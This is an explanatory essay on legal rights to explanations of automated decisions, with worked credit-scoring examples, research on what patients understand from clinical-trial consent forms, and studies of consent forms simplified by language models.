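# Do plain-language explanations of automated decisions produce real understanding?

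## The right to an explanation, and how understanding is measured

A right to an explanation applies when someone uses an automated system to make a decision about a person, such as whether to grant them a loan, a job interview or a state benefit. Whoever uses the system must tell that person, the *decision subject*, the reasons for the decision in language they can follow. The European Union has one such right in its data protection law and another in its AI Act. In the United States, federal law has had one for credit since the 1970s, and Colorado and California will start applying broader ones on 1 January 2027. The usual argument for these rights is that people can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. That argument holds only if decision subjects understand the explanations they receive and those explanations are true. Lawmakers can require both, but whether either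 happens is an empirical question.

### CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading European case began with a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend the contract with a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her too poor a risk. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. It had already sent her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had carried equal weight in it. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had been produced.

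CK won the ruling, but the firm sent her no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, still rejected her application, saying the firm had done its duty. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed a problem worse than vagueness. The information she had been given showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the firm's assessment that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month, the reason she was refused the contract.

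The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the Vienna court's questions on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 22(3), that person may demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. CK could direct her demand at the credit agency because the SCHUFA judgment of 2023 had treated a credit score as itself a decision when the company buying it relies on it heavily. The Court held that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest decisions under Article 22(3), and that they cannot make proper use of that right without first understanding the reasons. It concluded that Article 15 affords "a genuine right to an explanation".

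The Court said that such an explanation must set out the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data went into the decision. It must do so in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the process is concise and intelligible enough. A company cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The accompanying press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, goes slightly further than the judgment and says the person should be able to understand both which data the system used and how it used them.

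The firm must explain the contradiction that the Vienna court had found, including how the "actual" result came about and why it differs from the one the firm communicated to CK. Trade secrecy does not remove this duty. If the firm thinks an explanation would expose a secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case. Austrian law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as one of its provisions did.

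The word "actually" makes *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what really produced the decision, a legal requirement alongside intelligibility. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The Vienna court had also asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can determine that it is accurate, and a court-appointed expert had listed what CK would need to do this. The Court of Justice did not adopt that test. A different part of Article 15 lets CK check that the data about her are correct, but she will mostly have to trust the firm's description of how the system used those data, or persuade an authority or a judge to investigate.

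### Other explanation rights in December 2026

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi, on behalf of European digital rights groups, objected in *Assessment of the first draft* that the rewrite might make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. By March 2026 the Council presidency, negotiating for the member states' governments, had removed the rewrite from its draft compromise, which would leave Article 22 unchanged. The same draft kept a change that would let a company refuse an access request if it could show that the request was made with abusive intent. People get explanations under Article 15 through access requests,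 so this change may matter more to someone in CK's position than the deleted one. The draft was a negotiating text, and the European Parliament still had to agree to any change.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output even if a human is involved. The person affected may demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

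It is doubtful whether anyone can invoke the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published nine days earlier, the AI Omnibus, postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed part, so read literally it already applies. But the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. The literal reading looks stronger, since Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in Annex III, but an applicant who relies on it now should expect the bank's argument. She may also have trouble finding someone to complain to, because several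 member states had not yet appointed the authorities that are to supervise such systems.

American credit law is older and more direct. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. Citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, which comes close to the European wording. But the official commentary allows the lender to name the factors without explaining them. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too short. The regulators also thought that giving more than four reasons was unlikely to be helpful.

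In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. A May 2026 trade report described a new circular on the subject, but this is unconfirmed, so it is unclear what guidance on algorithms, if any, the bureau now endorses. The duty to give specific reasons applies either way, because it comes from the regulation, and a circular only explains how the bureau interprets that regulation.

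Colorado extends the idea from credit to jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an organisation's automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone. The organisation then has 30 days to send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The notice must also explain how to get more information, correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the organisation must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It does not have to include the reasons for the decision, which were required under the 2024 act that this one replaced and that never took effect.

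The Colorado Department of Law has tried to put the reasons back by regulation. Its August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required organisations to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately, and any organisation that could not do so would have been in breach. In one of the sample letters, a landlord tells a tenant that her deposit is 2,500 dollars, the top of the range for such flats, because her application did not show enough rental history. If the reason was a score, the landlord would have had to give her the score and the data behind it. The Department replaced this text with an interim draft on 6 October, and business objected to that version too. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making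 Technology Act* that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a proprietary model. He expected the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect, so companies may not know whether their notices must contain reasons until just before they start sending them.

Colorado's new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with no conditions on that date. Some lawyers have nevertheless attached them. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, made the date depend on the Attorney General finishing the rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentioned a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI, which was filed in April 2026 against the earlier act. Neither the rulemaking nor the lawsuit had changed the date by late November, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave it on 20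 November. California's rules start on the same day. They entitle people to learn how a system processed their information, including its parameters and the specific output, but they apply only to systems that substantially replace human decision-making, and only to businesses above certain thresholds of size or data use.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Colorado act, and an organisation usually gets 60 days to fix a curable violation before enforcement begins. CK got as far as she did because she could go to court herself when the city would not enforce the ruling in her favour, but the Colorado act would give someone in her position no right to sue.

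### One refusal, explained several ways

Most of these laws leave the form of the explanation fairly open, and the common forms differ in what they tell a reader. An invented lender makes the differences easy to see. It scores every applicant by a rule with three inputs:

score = 2 × income (in thousands) − 30 × missed payments − 0.5 × debt ratio (in per cent)

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant has an income of 40,000, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 80 per cent. Her score is 80 − 30 − 40 = 10, so the lender refuses her.

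The lender could send her *reason codes*, a short ranked list of the factors that counted most against her. American borrowers get these in Regulation B letters. Hers might list a missed payment, then her debt ratio, then her income. To rank the factors, the lender has to decide what "counted against her" means, which requires comparing her with somebody else.

*Feature attribution* makes the comparison explicit by giving each input a number for how far it moved the output from a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, with an income of 45,000, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 50 per cent, who scores 90 − 0 − 25 = 65. The refused applicant earns 5,000 less, which lowers her score by 10 points. Her missed payment lowers it by 30, and her debt ratio, which is 30 percentage points higher, lowers it by 15. The contributions of −10, −30 and −15 add up to −55, the difference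 between her score of 10 and the average applicant's 65. Sorting them by size gives the reason codes above.

The choice of baseline can change which reason comes first. If the lender had compared her with a comfortably approved customer who had an income of 60,000, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 70 per cent, the contributions would have been −40, −30 and −5. Income would then come first on her list of reasons and the debt ratio would count for little, even though the applicant, the rule and the refusal are the same and the arithmetic is right in both cases.

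A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to be different. For this applicant, an income of 45,000 would have been enough, since 90 − 30 − 40 = 20. The Court of Justice thought this kind of explanation might be enough for CK, and it is short, concrete and free of technical terms. But a debt ratio of 60 per cent or a clean payment record would also have got her the loan, so the lender has to choose which to mention. The income explanation names the factor that came last in her first list of reasons. It may help her more if she wants to change her circumstances and apply again (*recourse*) than if she wants to argue that the refusal was wrong (*contesting*).

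Counterfactuals also hold everything else fixed, though in practice other factors usually change too. If the debt ratio is her debt divided by her income, a pay rise would also have lowered the ratio, so an income a little under 44,000 would have been enough.

Anyone can check these figures on paper because the model has only three inputs and a straight-line rule. A commercial scoring model may have hundreds of interacting inputs, so the lender needs software to estimate their contributions or search for a counterfactual, and the applicant cannot redo the calculation.

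### What counts as understanding

The European and American rules mostly regulate the text of an explanation. They require it to be concise, plain or specific, and Colorado's August draft would require mailed notices to use at least 12-point type. None of the rules requires anyone to find out what readers know after reading the explanation. Researchers who want to find out must first decide what to measure, and studies of "understanding" have often measured different things.

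*Felt understanding* is how well a person says she understands, whatever a test would show. Researchers usually ask for a rating, for instance from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The question is easy to ask, and the answer matters in itself because someone who thinks she has understood has little reason to ask for more. But a rating may only reflect *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. A letter telling the applicant only that her income was too low would be easy to read, and might well leave her feeling better informed than a table of contributions would. But it would omit the missed payment that took 30 points off her score.

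*Measured understanding* is what a person can correctly recall, restate, predict or apply on a test. These tests vary widely in difficulty. In a recognition test, the researcher shows a loan applicant a list (missed payments, age, debt ratio, postcode) and asks which of these counted against her. She can earn some marks by guessing or by vaguely remembering the words. In a free recall test, she has to name the reasons without a list. This is harder, but it measures memory as well as comprehension, and memory is arguably irrelevant for an automated decision because she has the letter at home and can reread it before she writes to the lender.

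In a restatement test, the reader puts the explanation in her own words, and researchers score her answer against a checklist. This catches readers who can copy out "debt ratio" without knowing what it is a ratio of. It takes more work because someone has to read and mark every answer. Two markers may also disagree about how loose a paraphrase can be before it is wrong.

In a prediction test, the researcher describes a new case and asks what the system would decide. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 50,000, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 90 per cent. The score is 100 − 30 − 45 = 25, and the lender approves. Someone who had read only the first applicant's reason codes would probably expect a refusal, because the second applicant has the same missed payment and more debt. The counterfactual is not enough to predict the decision either. The second applicant earns more than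 the 45,000 that would have been enough for the first, but also owes more, and the explanation does not show how income and debt trade off.

The table of contributions does better, provided the lender also discloses the baseline applicant, the baseline score of 65 and the approval mark of 20. A patient reader can then work out that a thousand in income adds 2 points and a percentage point of debt subtracts half a point, and arrive at 25. This works only because the rule is linear. The formula would be easiest, at least for a reader comfortable with arithmetic. So for a system this small, the explanation that would score best on a prediction test is very nearly the one that the Court of Justice ruled insufficient by itself, and a researcher's choice of test can decide which kind of explanation looks better. With two possible outcomes, a guesser is right half the time, so one correct prediction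 is little evidence of understanding.

*Appreciation* is grasping that information applies to one's own case, beyond being able to repeat it. The idea comes from work on patients' capacity to consent to treatment, where a person may recite the risks of an operation perfectly and still believe that they apply only to other people. The loan applicant could likewise repeat that "missed payments count against applicants" without seeing that this applies to her. To test for appreciation, a researcher would ask her what the lender held against her and what would happen if she applied again tomorrow with the same figures.

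How she understands the phrase can matter a great deal when she contests the decision. Suppose she has never missed a payment and the one on her file is a clerical error. Her corrected score would be 80 − 0 − 40 = 40, twice what she needs. She will know something is wrong if she understands that the lender has recorded a missed payment against her, but she has no reason to check her file if she takes the phrase as a general remark about how lenders treat people.

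## What patients who signed consent forms understood

Before patients can join a clinical trial, the investigators have to explain it to them and get their signed consent. The rules for consent forms, like the laws on explaining automated decisions, mostly govern what the text says. But since about 1980, researchers have also tested what patients who signed the forms understood.

### The pooled surveys

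*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies published by October 2013. Some studies covered more than one group, so the analysis has 135 cohorts of 8 to 1,789 people. Most cohorts were adult patients, and 34 were parents or guardians who had consented for a child. A third of the cohorts came from cancer trials. Tam and colleagues excluded simulated trials with healthy volunteers and studies that tried to improve understanding, so their results describe ordinary consent to real research.

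For each element of consent, the meta-analysis averaged the share of participants who had understood it, using a random-effects model, which allows the true share to differ between studies.

| Element of consent | Average share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| Being in a research study | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Voluntary participation | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
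| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Participants did best on ideas they would know from ordinary life, such as being free to leave, and worst on ideas specific to experiments. People with less education were less likely to understand randomisation and placebo, and critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk.

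Each row averages a different set of studies. The withdrawal row, for example, covers 79 studies and the placebo row only 15. We therefore can't calculate from the table what share of participants understood everything they had agreed to, though in any one group that share can't be higher than the share who understood the least-understood element.

Tam and colleagues also compared older studies with newer ones and found no significant change in understanding of any element over 30 years. They suggested that participants might already understand as much as they ever will, that trials might have become harder to explain, that investigators might not have tried hard enough, or that the analysis might have been too weak to detect an improvement. The last explanation deserves some weight. The estimate for placebo came from only 15 studies and had an interval of 38% to 68%, so understanding could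 have risen by several points without being detected. A large improvement in understanding of withdrawal would have been much easier to detect.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, accepted only studies that had published their questionnaires, and excluded interviews and people's ratings of their own understanding. They listed the results of the remaining 14 studies without averaging them. The results varied widely. In an Argentine rheumatology study, 10% of participants understood randomisation, compared with 96% in one group of candidates for an American HIV vaccine trial. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska concluded that only a small minority understood randomisation, placebo and risks, and that their participants had generally done worse than those in the 2015 analysis.

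There is little evidence for that comparison. Twelve of the 14 studies were already in the 2015 analysis, so the review is mostly a stricter selection from the same evidence and can't show that understanding has since fallen. In several of the 14, half or more of the participants understood randomisation, which is not a small minority. The review also presents 69.6% for understanding a study's purpose and 54.9% for naming a risk as its own results, but both are averages that Tam and colleagues had already published.

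### Guessing, forgetting and who gets asked

Guessing inflates some of these scores. Suppose half the participants in a survey know whether they can withdraw, and the other half guess at random on a true-or-false question. About 75% will answer correctly and be counted as having understood. By the same arithmetic, a result of 52% on a true-or-false question could mean that only 4% knew the answer.

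This correction can't be applied directly to the averages in the table, because they mix questionnaires with interviews and because people who firmly believe a wrong answer don't guess. But the format of the questions mattered. Studies that used open-ended questions found lower understanding of the trial's purpose, of voluntary participation and of withdrawal, and fewer of their participants could name a risk.

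Forgetting, by contrast, makes people look less well informed than they were when they signed. Some researchers tested participants within an hour of consent, while others waited years. The largest study in the 2015 analysis interviewed 1,789 people 5.1 years after an American cholesterol trial. Someone who can't name a risk after five years may have known several on the day she signed. She may also have learned things during the trial that she didn't know when she signed.

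Tam and colleagues found that participants tested later were less likely to understand confidentiality or name a risk, but they found no such effect for randomisation. Forgetting is therefore probably not the main reason for the low score on randomisation, though this is based on comparing different studies of different people. Understanding can also be poor soon after consent. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, researchers questioned participants within 48 hours, and only 21% of rural participants understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 85% of urban ones.

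Letting people consult the consent form while they answer questions keeps the test from depending on memory. In a small Italian study in the 2021 review, people with multiple sclerosis could look up the answers in the form. All of them knew that they could withdraw, but correct answers about benefits still ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether they found the right passage.

The surveys also missed many patients. Response rates in the 2015 analysis ranged from 9.3% to 100%, and few studies included patients who had refused to join a trial. Some of those patients may have refused because they understood that chance would decide their treatment and disliked the idea. Information on whether the interviewer was also a trial investigator was available for only 79 of the 135 cohorts. This could matter if patients are reluctant to tell their own doctor that they didn't understand the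 explanation.

Even with a perfect test, researchers would have to decide how much understanding is enough. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials examined nine studies of rewritten documents, and only one proposed a minimum score, 70%.

### The therapeutic misconception

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz described a misunderstanding that many of these tests would miss. Many of the patients they interviewed in psychiatric trials believed that someone had chosen their medication because it was best for them. The researchers called this the *therapeutic misconception*, a trial participant's false belief that the research is designed around her personal treatment needs.

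Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* describes an interview with a 25-year-old college-educated woman in a trial that compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew the researchers wanted to find out which treatment worked best. Without prompting, she described the three groups and said assignment would be random and double-blind, meaning that neither she nor her doctors would know which treatment she was getting. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea, added "I hope it isn't by chance", and suggested that each person would probably receive the medication she needed. Asked what "random" meant, she correctly answered, "By lottery, by chance". She wondered aloud whether her own trial worked that way, and concluded that it did not.

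She would have passed both a recall test and a restatement test, but she lacked appreciation because she did not apply the lottery to herself. Horng and Grady (2003), in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, described the same pattern in a schizophrenia trial, where some participants understood the idea of random assignment to a placebo but could not imagine it happening to them. They trusted the investigator to give them the best possible care, and assignment by lottery did not fit that expectation.

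*When Does Therapeutic Misconception Affect Surrogates' or Subjects' Decision Making* (Dunn and Palmer, 2017) quotes a later passage in which Lidz and other colleagues attribute this to different starting points. Researchers think of a trial as a way to find out whether a treatment works, while most participants are thinking about their own medical problems. A patient whose doctors have for years chosen drugs to suit her has good reason to expect the next doctor to do the same. If she then reads that chance will decide her treatment, she can hold on to that expectation by taking the sentence as a description of how trials work in general. On this account, a clearer definition of "random" would not have helped the woman in the interview, who could already define it.

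The misconception was common among the 88 psychiatric research participants in *False hopes and best data* (Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, 1987). According to Psychiatric News, 60% did not know that assignment was random, 50% believed that the researchers would adjust their dose to their clinical needs, and 40% expected their needs to determine which treatment they got. Appelbaum's group interviewed participants immediately after they consented, so forgetting can't explain these answers.

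Researchers have since found such confusion in groups very different from psychiatric patients, in whom some had argued it should be expected. In *Could the Decision of Trial Participation Precede the Informed Consent Process?*, a study of a trial in Burkina Faso, only 41 of 162 respondents remembered that the children did not all get the same medication. Even among those who did, interviews revealed a belief that each child's constitution or health problems determined the treatment.

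Another study, *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents*, asked adolescents about a hypothetical trial of drugs that prevent HIV infection. It explained random assignment by comparing it to a coin toss, and their answers suggested that they understood what this implied. Over half still assumed that the investigator would give them whichever drug was best for their health. This belief had no significant correlation with whether they chose to take part, so it may not have changed many decisions, at least about a hypothetical trial.

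An odd answer about randomisation can be an objection rather than a misunderstanding. Choi, Choi and Lee (2019), in *Challenges in informed consent decision-making in Korean clinical research*, interviewed 21 cancer patients and relatives, one of whom said, "It is wrong to randomly allocate", and that only doctors had the right to decide. This person may not have understood the trial, or may have understood randomisation and objected to it, and a marker with a checklist might not be able to tell which.

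### Mistaken odds and hope

Researchers have used "therapeutic misconception" loosely, often to mean any overconfidence about a trial. Horng and Grady used three imaginary patients to distinguish it from two other things. All three have advanced colon cancer and want to join a phase I trial, which tests how much of a new drug people can safely take. The investigator puts the chance of benefit at 5%.

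Mark thinks the trial is meant to find out how well the drug will shrink his tumour, and he puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more. He has the therapeutic misconception. Susan knows that the trial is about safe doses, and that her own dose may be too low to help her or high enough to cause severe side effects, but she also puts her chance of benefit at around 30%. Horng and Grady called her mistake *therapeutic misestimation*. Thomas knows the trial's purpose and knows that only 5% of patients benefit, and he hopes to be one of them. Horng and Grady called this *therapeutic optimism* and saw nothing wrong with it.

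Horng and Grady thought Mark's mistake the most serious, because he is agreeing to something other than what the researchers are offering him. How much a mistake like Susan's matters depends on its size and on the person. A cellist who expects a 10% chance of hearing loss when the real figure is 90% has hardly made an informed choice. Horng and Grady would sometimes tolerate even a misconception like Mark's, for instance in a late-stage trial where participants get much the same care as ordinary patients. Appelbaum has taken a stricter view. He argues that if a patient's knowing agreement is what justifies her giving up care tailored to her, her consent is invalid if she doesn't appreciate what she is giving up.

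The distinction affects how to read the statistics. Tam and colleagues reported that 62.4% of participants had no therapeutic misconception, but they defined the misconception as being unaware that success was uncertain. Mark, Horng and Grady's model case of therapeutic misconception, puts his chances nearer 30% than 100%, so he knows that success is uncertain. Taken literally, Tam and colleagues' definition would count him among those without the misconception.

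Appelbaum, Lidz and their collaborators published a scale in 2012 that came closer to the original idea. Participants answer questions such as whether a study is designed to give everyone the treatment that best fits their individual needs. In trials at four American medical centres, 101 participants (50.5%) showed evidence of the misconception on at least one of three dimensions. The study had 220 participants, but the percentages appear to be calculated from 200.

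Experts don't always agree on the right answers, either. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) describes a workshop where specialists considered a test question about the purpose of a study. They agreed that "only to help patients enrolled in the study" was wrong, but split over whether the correct answer was to help future patients only or to help both groups. Some of them would therefore say that a participant who chose "both" had the misconception, while others would say the participant understood. The group settled on a narrower definition, under which people have the misconception if they don't understand that the defining purpose of research is to produce general knowledge, even if they may also benefit from taking part.

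Doctors and nurses who run trials disagree about the main purpose of trials. In *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials* (2001), Joffe, Cook and colleagues surveyed cancer patients at three Boston hospitals and the staff who had obtained their consent. CancerNetwork's *language problems may contribute misconceptions about trials* reported that 25% of the patients and 54% of the staff did not agree that trials are done mainly to benefit future patients. Some patients may therefore have picked up the misconception from the person explaining the trial.

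### Feeling informed

Joffe and colleagues designed the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) to compare what patients know about their trial, tested in one part, with how well the same patients say they understood it, asked in the other. They mailed it to 287 patients within 14 days of signing a consent form, and 207 replied, according to CancerNetwork's *simplified forms can reduce anxiety and increase patient satisfaction*.

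Atal, Dunne and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, gave an adapted questionnaire to 15 pregnant women in Galway who had joined a placebo-controlled trial of the drug metformin for gestational diabetes. The women averaged 72.4 out of 100 on the knowledge part and 91.7 on the self-rating. They understood randomisation and withdrawal well, but many did not understand that the treatment was non-standard or that the trial carried extra risks.

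The women's self-ratings averaged 19 points higher than their knowledge scores, but the two scales measure different things and can't be compared point for point. On the knowledge part, a correct answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns nothing, so a woman who was unsure about everything would score 50. The self-rating converts an average between 1 and 5 into a score out of 100, so a woman who gave herself 4 throughout would get 75. The results do show that the women felt well informed while missing some important facts, though the averages are rough because there were only 15 women.

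The Argentine rheumatology study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review is larger and easier to interpret. Of its 105 participants, 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. So at least 37% overestimated their knowledge, by the researchers' standard. A more lenient standard for a high score would shrink the gap, but 27.6% scored low.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspected that doctors take such patients' satisfaction as a sign that the explanation worked. A high self-rating may have little to do with the text. One of the Korean participants said the leaflet wasn't difficult, explaining that having already decided to join made it easy to accept "the way they wrote".

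## Trials of clearer forms, teach-back and other aids

Researchers have run trials of ways to improve patients' understanding since at least 1969. The most common approach is to rewrite the consent form in simpler language, and hospitals have a financial reason to try it. In 1999, the University of South Florida and Tampa General Hospital agreed to pay $3.8 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of trial participants. According to Boston University's *From Readability to Comprehension* (2016), a key issue in the settlement was that the consent form was written far above the reading level of the people who signed it.

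### What readability formulas measure

The usual check on a form is the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which is built into Microsoft Word. It estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati (2003), in *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability*, printed sample consent text from American medical schools at several levels of difficulty. One of the harder passages begins, "Your participation in this study is strictly voluntary." The sentence has 8 words and 17 syllables, so its grade is 3.12 + 25.08 − 15.59 = 12.6, about the end of high school. An easier passage begins, "Taking part in this study is your choice." This sentence also has 8 words but only 10 syllables, so its grade is 3.12 + 14.75 − 15.59 = 2.3, about ten grades lower.

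The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. "Taking part in this study is your job" is false but also scores 2.3, as does "Parking at this clinic is free all day," which has nothing to do with the patient's rights. Short words can also be jargon. "Chance will pick your arm" scores below zero, but it may alarm a patient who doesn't know that trial staff call a treatment group an "arm." Similarly, the sentence "Your income was too low" in a lender's letter gets the same grade whether or not income was the reason for the refusal.

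Medical schools often failed even this undemanding check. Paasche-Orlow and colleagues searched 114 schools' websites for sample text provided to investigators by review boards, the committees that approve research on people. Sixty-one boards had set a maximum reading grade, most often the 8th. Only 8% of those boards met their own standard, and their text averaged 2.8 grades above it. The true gap was probably larger, because Word's version of the formula stopped at grade 12. For text from 24 schools, a formula with a higher ceiling gave an average grade of 13.0 instead of 10.7.

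Schools that had recently come under federal oversight had slightly easier text, averaging 10.2 compared with 10.9 elsewhere. Ten years later, *Readability of Consent Form Templates* (Paasche-Orlow, Brancati and colleagues, 2013) found some improvement, most often at schools that federal officials had investigated, but boards still often failed to meet their own standards.

### Shorter and simpler forms

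Trials show mixed results on whether easier text improves understanding. In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 interventions published up to September 2010. Simplified or redesigned forms significantly improved understanding in 9 of 22 comparisons.

For the 11 studies of such forms with enough data to combine, the review gives an average effect of 1.73 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.47). This is a standardised mean difference, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. With a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is common on consent tests, an effect of 1.73 would be a very large gain, about 26 points. But the review also lists average scores for 21 of the 22 comparisons, and none shows a gain that large.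 The biggest is 22 points, in a small 1969 trial whose readers were hospital employees, and the median is 3 points.

The pooled figure also mixes very different results. The average effect was 2.23 in simulations, where people imagined joining a study, but only 0.57 in real studies, with an interval that included zero. It seems safer to assume that the benefit for real patients is modest.

The HIV treatment trial START provided a much larger test with real participants. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of its sites to use a standard consent form and 77 to use a concise one. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* reports the results for 4,229 participants. Of those who got the concise form, 80.2% understood the purpose of randomisation, compared with 82% of those who got the standard one. This difference was within the 7.5-point loss the researchers had decided beforehand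 to accept. The concise form saved people reading time without harming their understanding, but it didn't improve it.

A recent experiment suggests that consent forms can be too short. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues made 14-page and 3-page versions of a 21-page form from a real stroke-prevention trial. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three forms while imagining they were patients, and then answer 14 questions without looking back at it.

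| Form | Words | Reading grade | Average score | Felt well or very well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% | 93.2% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% | 96.2% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% | 95.9% |

The medium form clearly beat both others, while the difference between the long and short forms could easily be chance. The medium and short forms had nearly the same reading grade, so reading grade can't explain the 10-point gap between them. More readers of the short form wanted further information about the study's procedures, so it may have left out too much. The medium form also had tables and timelines that the long one lacked, so it is hard to say how much of its advantage came from plainer wording. Almost everyone felt well informed, whichever form they had read.

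*Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* (Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues, 2024) also found that 192 adults in Georgia did significantly better with a simplified form. Very simple text may help more than moderately simple text. In one American trial, cataract patients who received a 2nd-grade-level information sheet as well as the doctor's explanation scored 10.8 out of 12, compared with 7.7 for those who had only the explanation. Patients with an 8th-grade-level sheet scored 9.1, which was not significantly better than no sheet. This is weak evidence, because the trial had only 100 patients in four groups and a high risk of bias.

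### Consent forms rewritten by language models

Simplifying a form with a language model takes almost no work, and in most studies it lowers the reading grade. *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* (2024) used GPT-4 to simplify surgical consent forms from 15 American academic medical centres. The median grade fell from 13.9 to 8.9, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, an October 2026 review. Three physicians who co-wrote the study judged that the content had stayed comparable, and a malpractice defence lawyer found the old and new forms equally sufficient in law. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality*, ChatGPT lowered the reading level of plastic-surgery forms by about three grades when the researchers didn't specify a target.

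Other reviewers have been less satisfied with the content. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on Korean consent forms for liver surgery that were edited by a model. The edits shortened the sentences and improved two readability measures, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risks lower than before. *Large language models in patient education* describes a study in which plastic surgeons rated ChatGPT's consent documents for eyelid surgery less accurate and informative than the originals.

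*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of such results, covering 33 studies. In one, GPT-3.5 simplified its own answers to questions about ear, nose and throat treatment, which made them 43.6% more readable but lowered their quality by 11.6%. In another, ChatGPT invented 37% of the references it supplied.

Most of these tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now at least two years old, so current models probably make fewer such mistakes. Most of this research also tested the text and not the readers, a weakness that newer models wouldn't fix. The October 2026 review found that direct evidence was limited to simulations and document analyses, and that none of the rewriting studies showed better comprehension among patients.

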